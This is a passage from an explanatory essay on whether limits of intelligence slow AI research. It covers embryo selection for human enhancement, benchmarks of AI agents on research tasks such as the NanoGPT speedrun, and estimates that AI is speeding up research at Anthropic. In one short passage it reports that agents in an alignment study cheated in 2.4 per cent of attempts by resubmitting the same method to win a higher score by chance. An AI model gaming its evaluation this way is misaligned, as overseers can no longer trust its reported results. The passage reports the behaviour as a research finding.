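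Someone who accepts the shortfall claim could respond by trying to raise human intelligence first. Some people want to do this to help solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and they favour enhancing human intelligence so that abler people can work on alignment. They think people can build superintelligence, but that making it safe is too hard for present researchers.

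In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. Parents using in vitro fertilisation would have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predicted the highest intelligence.

| Number of embryos | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

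The gains grow slowly because each extra embryo is less likely to be the best so far. The figures assume that the predicted scores of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That would require genetic tests to account for about half of the variation in intelligence across the population. If they accounted for 5 per cent, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 3.6 points. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors of the time. Couples often have fewer than ten usable embryos, and not every embryo leads to a birth.

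Even gains as large as the optimistic estimates would mainly produce more people at levels of ability that already exist. If 10,000 couples of average intelligence each had a child who gained the full 11.5 points, the number of those children with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 13 to nearly 130. That would be valuable for a problem that needs ten more people of a rare but existing kind, as Edward Witten thinks Yang–Mills theory does, but much less so for a problem that needs somebody beyond the human range.

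Shulman and Bostrom discuss repeated embryo selection. Technicians would turn cells from the chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. When they wrote, researchers had made working eggs and sperm from stem cells only in mice. Adding 130 points to the average IQ of 100 gives 230, but a score that high has no clear meaning, because test designers define scores by comparison with people who exist. The genetic predictions are based on data from ordinary people, so they might fail for combinations of genes that nobody has ever had.

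The delay is probably the most serious practical objection. A child conceived by embryo selection in 2026 would be unlikely to finish a doctorate before the early 2050s, and repeated selection would need years of laboratory work before the first conception. The plan therefore makes most sense to someone who expects AI progress to stall for decades, or who thinks governments can be persuaded to halt it. Some contributors to online forums have proposed editing the genes of adults, which would be faster. But this would require safely making hundreds of changes in a large share of the brain's cells, and many of the relevant genes may have most of their effect before birth.

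There are other objections. Genes that predict success at school may work partly through personality, or raise the risk of some illnesses. The predictions are much less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. Rich parents would probably benefit first, and the history of eugenics gives good reason to fear pressure on parents who refuse. For those worried about AI, another risk is that the enhanced children would grow up to make AI more capable faster than they made it safe.

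Using existing talent better would take less time. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if Olympiad participants from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10 per cent more publications and received 17 per cent more citations. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but win 64 per cent of the gold medals, so many equally talented teenagers elsewhere probably never enter. Scholarships could bring some of them into research within a few years. If one of them then solved a problem that had held up the field, the obstacle would have been the field's failure to find able people rather than a shortage of human intelligence.

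## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

AI models of different ability can attempt the same research tasks, just as they did with the Erdős problems.

If an ability threshold limits an AI agent on some task, the agent's score should level off below the scores people reach, however much more time or money it gets. A more capable model with the same budget should level off at a higher score. If the score instead keeps rising slowly as the budget grows, a lack of ability slows progress but doesn't stop it. If a more capable model levels off at the same score, the obstacle is probably something else, such as measurements too noisy to show small gains, or the software the model uses to run programs and keep notes.

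### Agents that start fast and fall behind

RE-Bench, a test from 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems that a program can score. The agents did better under short time limits, but the experts overtook them under longer ones. METR (2026) cites the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce published research.

The apple-picking model predicts crossing curves for agents that run out of discoveries within their reach. But the curves would also cross if the agents' scores were still rising but more slowly than people's. An agent could fall behind on long tasks because it loses track of what it has already tried, which better software might fix. RE-Bench showed that the agents of 2024 made poor use of extra time, but it did not establish the reason.

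### The contest to train a small GPT-2 fastest

The best-documented case of people and agents working on the same research problem is a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants edit a shared program that trains a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. They may change almost anything about the training, and they set a record when the model reaches a fixed accuracy at predicting ordinary web text faster than in any earlier version. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 people set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

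The best-known contribution is Muon, an optimiser from October 2024. An optimiser is the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of examples. The proposed changes to a layer's weights form a matrix, in which a few patterns usually dominate. Muon rescales this matrix so that every pattern has about the same strength, which lets the network learn from the weaker ones too. This cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Companies have since used Muon to train far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many weights as the model in the contest.

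In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Muon was the breakthrough, but other deep ideas appeared as late as 2026, including a new way of pairing up parts of the network's attention mechanism. The shallow ideas included upgrading a software library and changing a single setting from 30 to 15.

Shallow and moderately difficult changes together produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold at the time, so the deep ones contributed a factor of only about 1.5. An agent without deep ideas could apparently have achieved most of the speed-up. However, many of the easier changes used techniques that researchers elsewhere had already invented. One record gained 30 per cent mostly by switching to a newly released library, which had itself taken sophisticated work to write. As fewer ready-made techniques remained, contestants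 had to invent more. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two of these made training about 1 per cent faster, one by replacing slow loops with library calls and the other by merging two GPU operations. Another agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake people had missed for months. METR rated all four changes as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records are no deeper, so these four cases don't show that agents are worse than people at deep ideas. Nobody disclosed how much the agents' runs cost or how many failed.

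### What $10,000 buys

In its July note, METR then compared agents with people more directly by estimating what each could achieve with the same amount of money. Two leading contestants told METR that six of their records, which had saved 9.8 per cent in total, had taken about 142 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record, and raised those estimates by 58 per cent because they were too low for these six. From this, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500.

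The 82 records probably took more work than the 1,650 hours METR estimates. The estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the contestants borrowed from, and much of the contestants' own thinking. One contestant put his background reflection and conversation at about 500 hours. The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

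People's progress showed no sign of levelling off. Each 1 per cent speedup took about as much work when the program ran in a minute and a half as when it ran in three minutes, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. If progress in this contest will eventually require more than human ability, people haven't yet slowed down as they near that point.

For the agents' trial, METR started six models from record 78, which trains the network in 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 GPUs, five days, and up to $10,000 to cover the GPUs and its own running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR timed them again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved 4 per cent for $10,000.

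METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become better value than the AI agent. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people need $10,000 for each 1 per cent, Opus 4.8 was still better value when its budget ran out, but if they need only $1,000, people become better value after about $120.

Opus 4.8's most useful change gave a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, which uses longer passages of text. GPT-5.5 found from timing logs that the program was loading its data inefficiently, and reorganised the loading for a gain of 0.4 per cent. The contest's maintainer liked the loading change best. He thought about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some ideas, such as freezing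 a large part of the network once its error was just above the target, because they exploited the exact target.

### Whether the agents had hit a ceiling

The results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 look most like an ability threshold, because these models found little or nothing early on and spending more didn't help. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time it doubled. If each doubling added 0.2 percentage points, for example, an agent would have to spend nearly $60 million to get from 1.5 to 4 per cent, when people could have made the same progress for $10,000. Nobody would pay that, so gains this slow amount to a ceiling in practice, even though no discovery is strictly out of reach.

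The budget was probably not the main problem. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its software let the agents waste a lot of GPU time. Better software would make the same gains cheaper, but METR doubts it would make them much larger. All six models used the same software, and the newer ones did better, so the models themselves were at least part of what limited the results.

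Noise also misled the agents, because the same program takes a slightly different time on each run. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If 650 equally fast programs were each timed once, the best would look about three standard deviations faster than average by chance. A careful researcher would time the best variant again before building on it, and METR's software allowed the agents to do that.

The starting point may have put the agents at a disadvantage, because record 78 already included some improvements by AI. Starting from a much older record would have given them an advantage, because they could have remembered later improvements instead of finding them. METR threw out an earlier set of runs from record 12 after Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements", which it had evidently learned in training. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records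 after 78.

Agents can improve a program much more when fewer people have already worked on it. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left an agent to improve his code for training a GPT-2-sized model, a project he calls autoresearch. Each trial took about five minutes on one GPU. Cunningham and Shetty report that in about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. The changes it kept included better optimiser settings and a multiplier that Karpathy had left out. Karpathy said that the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but that the agent's work was not yet novel research.

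That is seven times the gain Opus 4.8 made in METR's trial, although the agent probably wasn't more capable. Karpathy's code had presumably had less attention from people competing for speed, so it had more easy improvements left. About 34 of every 35 changes failed, but each failure took only five minutes.

### Newer models in the same contest

METR didn't test Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, has tested them on a different version of the contest. In that version, contestants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and the score is the number of training steps.

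In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on the company's spare GPUs. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, they had lowered the record from 2,990 steps, set by people, to 2,930. People then took the record back. According to *the era of (auto) research* (2026), a talk by Prime Intellect researcher Elie Bakouch, the company restarted its agents from the latest human records, and they improved on those too.

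Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, with eight GPUs for each run. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a person was 2,600, according to a summary with the same title on the website Plushcap. The table gives results from Prime Intellect's leaderboard, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days taken | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
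|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |

The best results are hard to compare because some models ran for much longer than others. But after 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap and Opus 4.8 had closed 16 per cent. Fable 5 kept improving for another week. So the newer model made faster progress and got further before levelling off, if it had levelled off at all.

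The leading models mostly used known techniques, so these results don't show that agents can invent an optimiser as original as Muon. This version of the contest also suits agents, because there is a large literature on optimisers and they only had to find a combination that worked.

### Research questions without a score

All these tasks give the agent a number to improve. Much of AI research has no such number, because researchers first have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so no agent could look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

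Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

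The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the researchers' early ideas. The agents did worse once those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

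A shortage of money doesn't explain the result, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, so the agent software used in the main runs probably didn't cause the result either.

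AI reviewers read the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. This looks like a failure of judgement, though the collaborators disagree about whether to call it a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. It's also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but none of the drafts was good, so we don't know whether it would have recognised a good one.

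The study's main weakness is its human baseline. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, and nobody gave other researchers the same question and six days. Many capable people might also have produced something unpublishable in that time. The study also covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Several of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

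Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in trial runs with its extended reasoning switched off. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5. They didn't have suitable access to Fable 5 for this study because Anthropic had deliberately restricted what the model could do in frontier AI research.

### Automated alignment researchers

Opus 4.8 did much better in another study from the same month. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents at Anthropic tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included agreeing with users' false beliefs, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and giving confident answers to questions the models couldn't answer.

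Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and apply it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the resulting model on three to five tests of the behaviour, and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents shared their results and built on each other's code.

The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to a further test of each that they had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was chosen from about 150, so its score includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't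 treat this as a direct comparison.

The agents weren't especially original. When they worked on the tendency to agree with users, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on a single approach that built on published work. Giving them a human researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference to their results. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

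### What easy checking changes

The same model was given days to work in both studies, but it failed at the open-ended questions and succeeded with the ten behaviours. The difference in results must therefore come largely from the tasks, which differ most obviously in how easily an agent could tell whether it had succeeded.

If each method has a 2 per cent chance of being a real advance, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 150 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one advance. With a reliable score for each attempt, the agent can tell which method worked and start the next round from it. The final result then depends on the agent's best idea, which it doesn't need the judgement to pick out in advance. In an open-ended project, the agent has to choose a direction before it knows whether it is any good, and a bad choice can use up all six days.

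Agents seem to do best where success is easy to check and people haven't already made the easy improvements. Scoring an entry in the speed contest is automatic and takes minutes, yet Opus 4.8 improved on record 78 by only 1.5 per cent. People had already spent well over a thousand hours on that one program, and had presumably made most of the easy improvements. Probably nobody had put comparable work into fixing these behaviours in these small models.

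*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a more direct test of the effect of checking. Jaffe and Sherburn had 20 models design experiments for eight problems in AI research. A separate agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the models' programming skill made little difference. The models and 24 human experts had 40 GPU-hours for each attempt. The study measured how much GPU time each model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem.

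On four of the problems, they also hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out whether it was making progress. Claude Opus 5 was about 1.1 times as efficient as the best experts when it had the score and 0.54 times as efficient when it didn't. The older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Hiding the score seems to have roughly halved both models' efficiency, though with only four problems the drops could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people who didn't have it either.

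Opus 5 without the score did much better than Opus 4.5 with it, perhaps partly because Opus 5 was better at building its own tests. It often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score badly. A more capable researcher can therefore create some of the feedback it lacks.

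### How far newer models have moved the limit

On all eight problems with the scores visible, GPT-4 had an efficiency of 0.03 compared with the best experts, and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, reached 2.3, though the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.4. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. So on well-defined problems of this size, the best model has probably passed the best of a small group of experts.

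Newer models also keep improving their work for longer. In the last quarter of the budget, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts got better, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. The newer models still have some of the weaknesses that METR found. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

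*Infrathon* (November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on six tasks each, all involving the software that runs AI systems. It compared one long run with two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU time. The long run won nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. For small components, the best of four short runs did about as well. This suggests that recent agents can build on their earlier work over a long task, and that several copies with less time each are a poor substitute.

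However, more resources don't always help. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents six days and 1,000 GPU-hours each to turn the same raw language model into a useful assistant, and compared the results with the assistant Nvidia had made from that model. On a typical test, the agent based on GPT-6 Astra closed 76 per cent of the gap between the raw model and Nvidia's version. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after using 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its assistant to those from two agents that had used about 1,000 each.

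One of those two agents, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved its assistant after Huang and colleagues gave each agent three more days and the votes that people had cast on its assistant. The DeepSeek agent's assistant went from 207 rating points behind Nvidia's to 35 behind. Its typical answer also grew from 61 tokens to 508, but the ratings were adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The agent was no more capable than before, so its first result understated what it could do once it knew what users wanted.

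The October tests provide much less evidence about deep ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But none of the human experts' submissions did either. Forty GPU-hours on a fixed problem may be too little for anyone to invent something like Muon, in which case the results don't show whether the models were incapable of deep ideas or had no need of them. A better test would give newer models and human researchers the same open question, of the kind that Opus 4.8 failed in the summer, with the same six days and the same budget.

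## Measured trends in AI progress and in AI's share of the research

Tests of AI agents last a few days and cover problems chosen in advance, while the overall rate of AI progress also reflects ideas that nobody thought to test. That rate should eventually fall if human researchers are close to the limit of their ability, and should jump if AI becomes far more useful to research once it reaches a certain level of ability.

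### Progress under human researchers

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much AI models have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra compute, and credit the remainder to better methods. But the remainder also includes gains from anything else that got better, such as the training text. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, thinks better data explains most of the remainder.

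In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell roughly threefold a year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Later estimates, which also cover the training that follows pretraining, are higher. One from 2025 is 3.5-fold a year, and Ho's own from February 2026 is tenfold. AI companies have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024, so the later figures involve more guesswork. As a simpler check, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

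Hans Gundlach's group, which found much slower progress for small models than for large ones, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. Ho's figures implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold by 2023. Gundlach's group could explain less than 100-fold of this with experiments on small models and a survey of other papers. Most of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

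An idea from 2017 became more valuable every year because companies kept buying chips. Measured efficiency could have kept rising for some time even if researchers had stopped having good ideas.

### What growing inputs can hide

Researchers made this progress with rapidly growing resources. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The compute behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. More recently, Anthropic tripled its staff in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

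With growth like this, an approaching limit can be hard to see until very late. Suppose that people have made 10 per cent of the discoveries within their reach, and that their cumulative effort triples each year. In the apple-picking model, the share discovered would rise to 27 per cent after one year, 61 after two, 94 after three and almost 100 after four. The total number of discoveries would more than double during the second year, so the trend would not seem alarming, but two years later people would have almost nothing left to find.

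Progress would also slow if the inputs stopped growing, even with no limit on ability. Suppose efficiency is proportional to all the research ever done, and research effort has been tripling each year. If effort then stayed constant, efficiency would rise about 2.1-fold in the next year, 1.5-fold in the year after and 1.3-fold in the third. Staff numbers can't triple for long, since a company with 5,000 employees would have nearly 300 million after ten years. A slowdown in the early 2030s could therefore be due entirely to slower growth in inputs, rather than a limit on intelligence.

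To spot an approaching limit, forecasters would have to compare progress with effort, as economists did when they found falling research productivity in other industries. In AI, efficiency and effort seem to have grown at about the same rate, which is reassuring. But the published estimates are averages over several years, so they can't show whether efficiency has begun to grow more slowly than effort.

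### Whether abilities arrive abruptly

Overall progress can be smooth even if individual abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while a version about a thirteenth the size got less than 10 per cent.

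Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a near miss. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only 3 per cent of the time. With 70 per cent accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 17 per cent of the time, and with 90 per cent accuracy, 59 per cent of the time. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a gradual improvement.

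Scoring doesn't explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which can give some warning of when it will appear in models without that training. A third group repeated the same training from different random starting points and found that some models learned a skill and others didn't, so an abrupt change between two models can reflect a gradual change in the odds of learning the skill.

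A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice, because research is often all-or-nothing too. If a project needs 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets 95 per cent of the steps right will finish fewer than 1 per cent of its projects. At 99 per cent it will finish 37 per cent of them, and at 99.9 per cent it will finish 90 per cent. A good researcher notices and repairs mistakes, which makes the rise less steep. But AI could still become useful for whole projects quite suddenly while its underlying ability improved steadily, and the sudden rise need not come at human level.

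### Jumps in single tests and a steady index

AI scores on several tests rose sharply in 2026. One of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March, 30 per cent in July and 63 per cent in September. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 per cent on the same day when run with software that used OpenAI's own method for managing long tasks, so the software around a model can account for a large part of a rise in scores.

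The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Stanford HAI (2026) says more generally that AI now takes only months to master tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is only slightly faster than the trend since 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 or 15 points a year.

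Both can be true because of how Epoch builds the index. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability and that each test has a difficulty and a steepness. A model far below a test's difficulty scores near zero, a model far above it scores near 100 per cent, and the score follows an S-shaped curve in between. On a fairly steep test, a gain of 15 capability points is enough to raise the score from 5 to 95 per cent. Epoch combines many tests of different difficulty, so scores on one are usually rising quickly while scores on others are still near zero or already near 100 per cent.

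The index's growth also roughly matches the growth in training compute and efficiency. A tenfold increase in either adds about 15 points. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined growth is 13.5-fold, which should add about 17 points a year. With Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same calculation gives about 25 points, which is more than the index has gained. Either that estimate is too high for this purpose or training compute has grown more slowly in recent years.

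The index has one clear change in trend. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The change came before AI agents could do much research, and around the time that companies began training models to reason. People can therefore nearly double the rate of progress through a new method, without much help from AI.

### How much of the research AI does

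In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

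According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings.

AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For a bigger speedup, AI also has to speed up the tasks that people still lead.

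People seem to have become the scarce resource. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another company report, in which Anthropic said that its agents worked more hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval. The share of sessions that involved setting up and supervising other AI systems rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The Decoder adds that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

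Engineers at Anthropic also submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, according to NDTV, though the company warns in its report that more code isn't necessarily better code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a measure closer to the judgement that Opus 4.8 lacked on open-ended questions. It compares research decisions by people and by Claude, and Anthropic again ran the comparison itself. Models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

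OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September. In *Research acceleration*, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but it is well short of human parity in research.

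### Whether progress has sped up

Until the autumn of 2026, the public evidence suggested that AI's help with research had made little difference to the overall rate of progress. In a report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. He read the public measures as showing no rise in the rate of progress, and pointed out that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had been flat.

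Anthropic's private view was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a confidential version of the August report that gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

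The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Its main result, quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

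Naam couldn't have seen this, because much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and that the rate of progress didn't otherwise change. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

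The size of the acceleration is much less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks the number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

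The measured rate of progress also depends on which tests an index includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks, and Epoch's gives more to advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding matters more for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. But a company that trains its models mainly for coding will also appear to progress faster on an index that favors coding.

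METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but is very unsure of the number and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also mentions METR's concerns that the tests favour tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

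Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

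### What a doubling requires

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling would be more remarkable than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

If compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. On the earlier figures, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined 13.5-fold. Two years of that growth in one year would be a 182-fold gain. Compute would still supply only 4.5-fold of this, so efficiency would have to rise about 40-fold in a year, as much as it would in 3.4 years of tripling. On Cotra's own assumptions, efficiency would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, a range she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

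If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in results, or about four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world.

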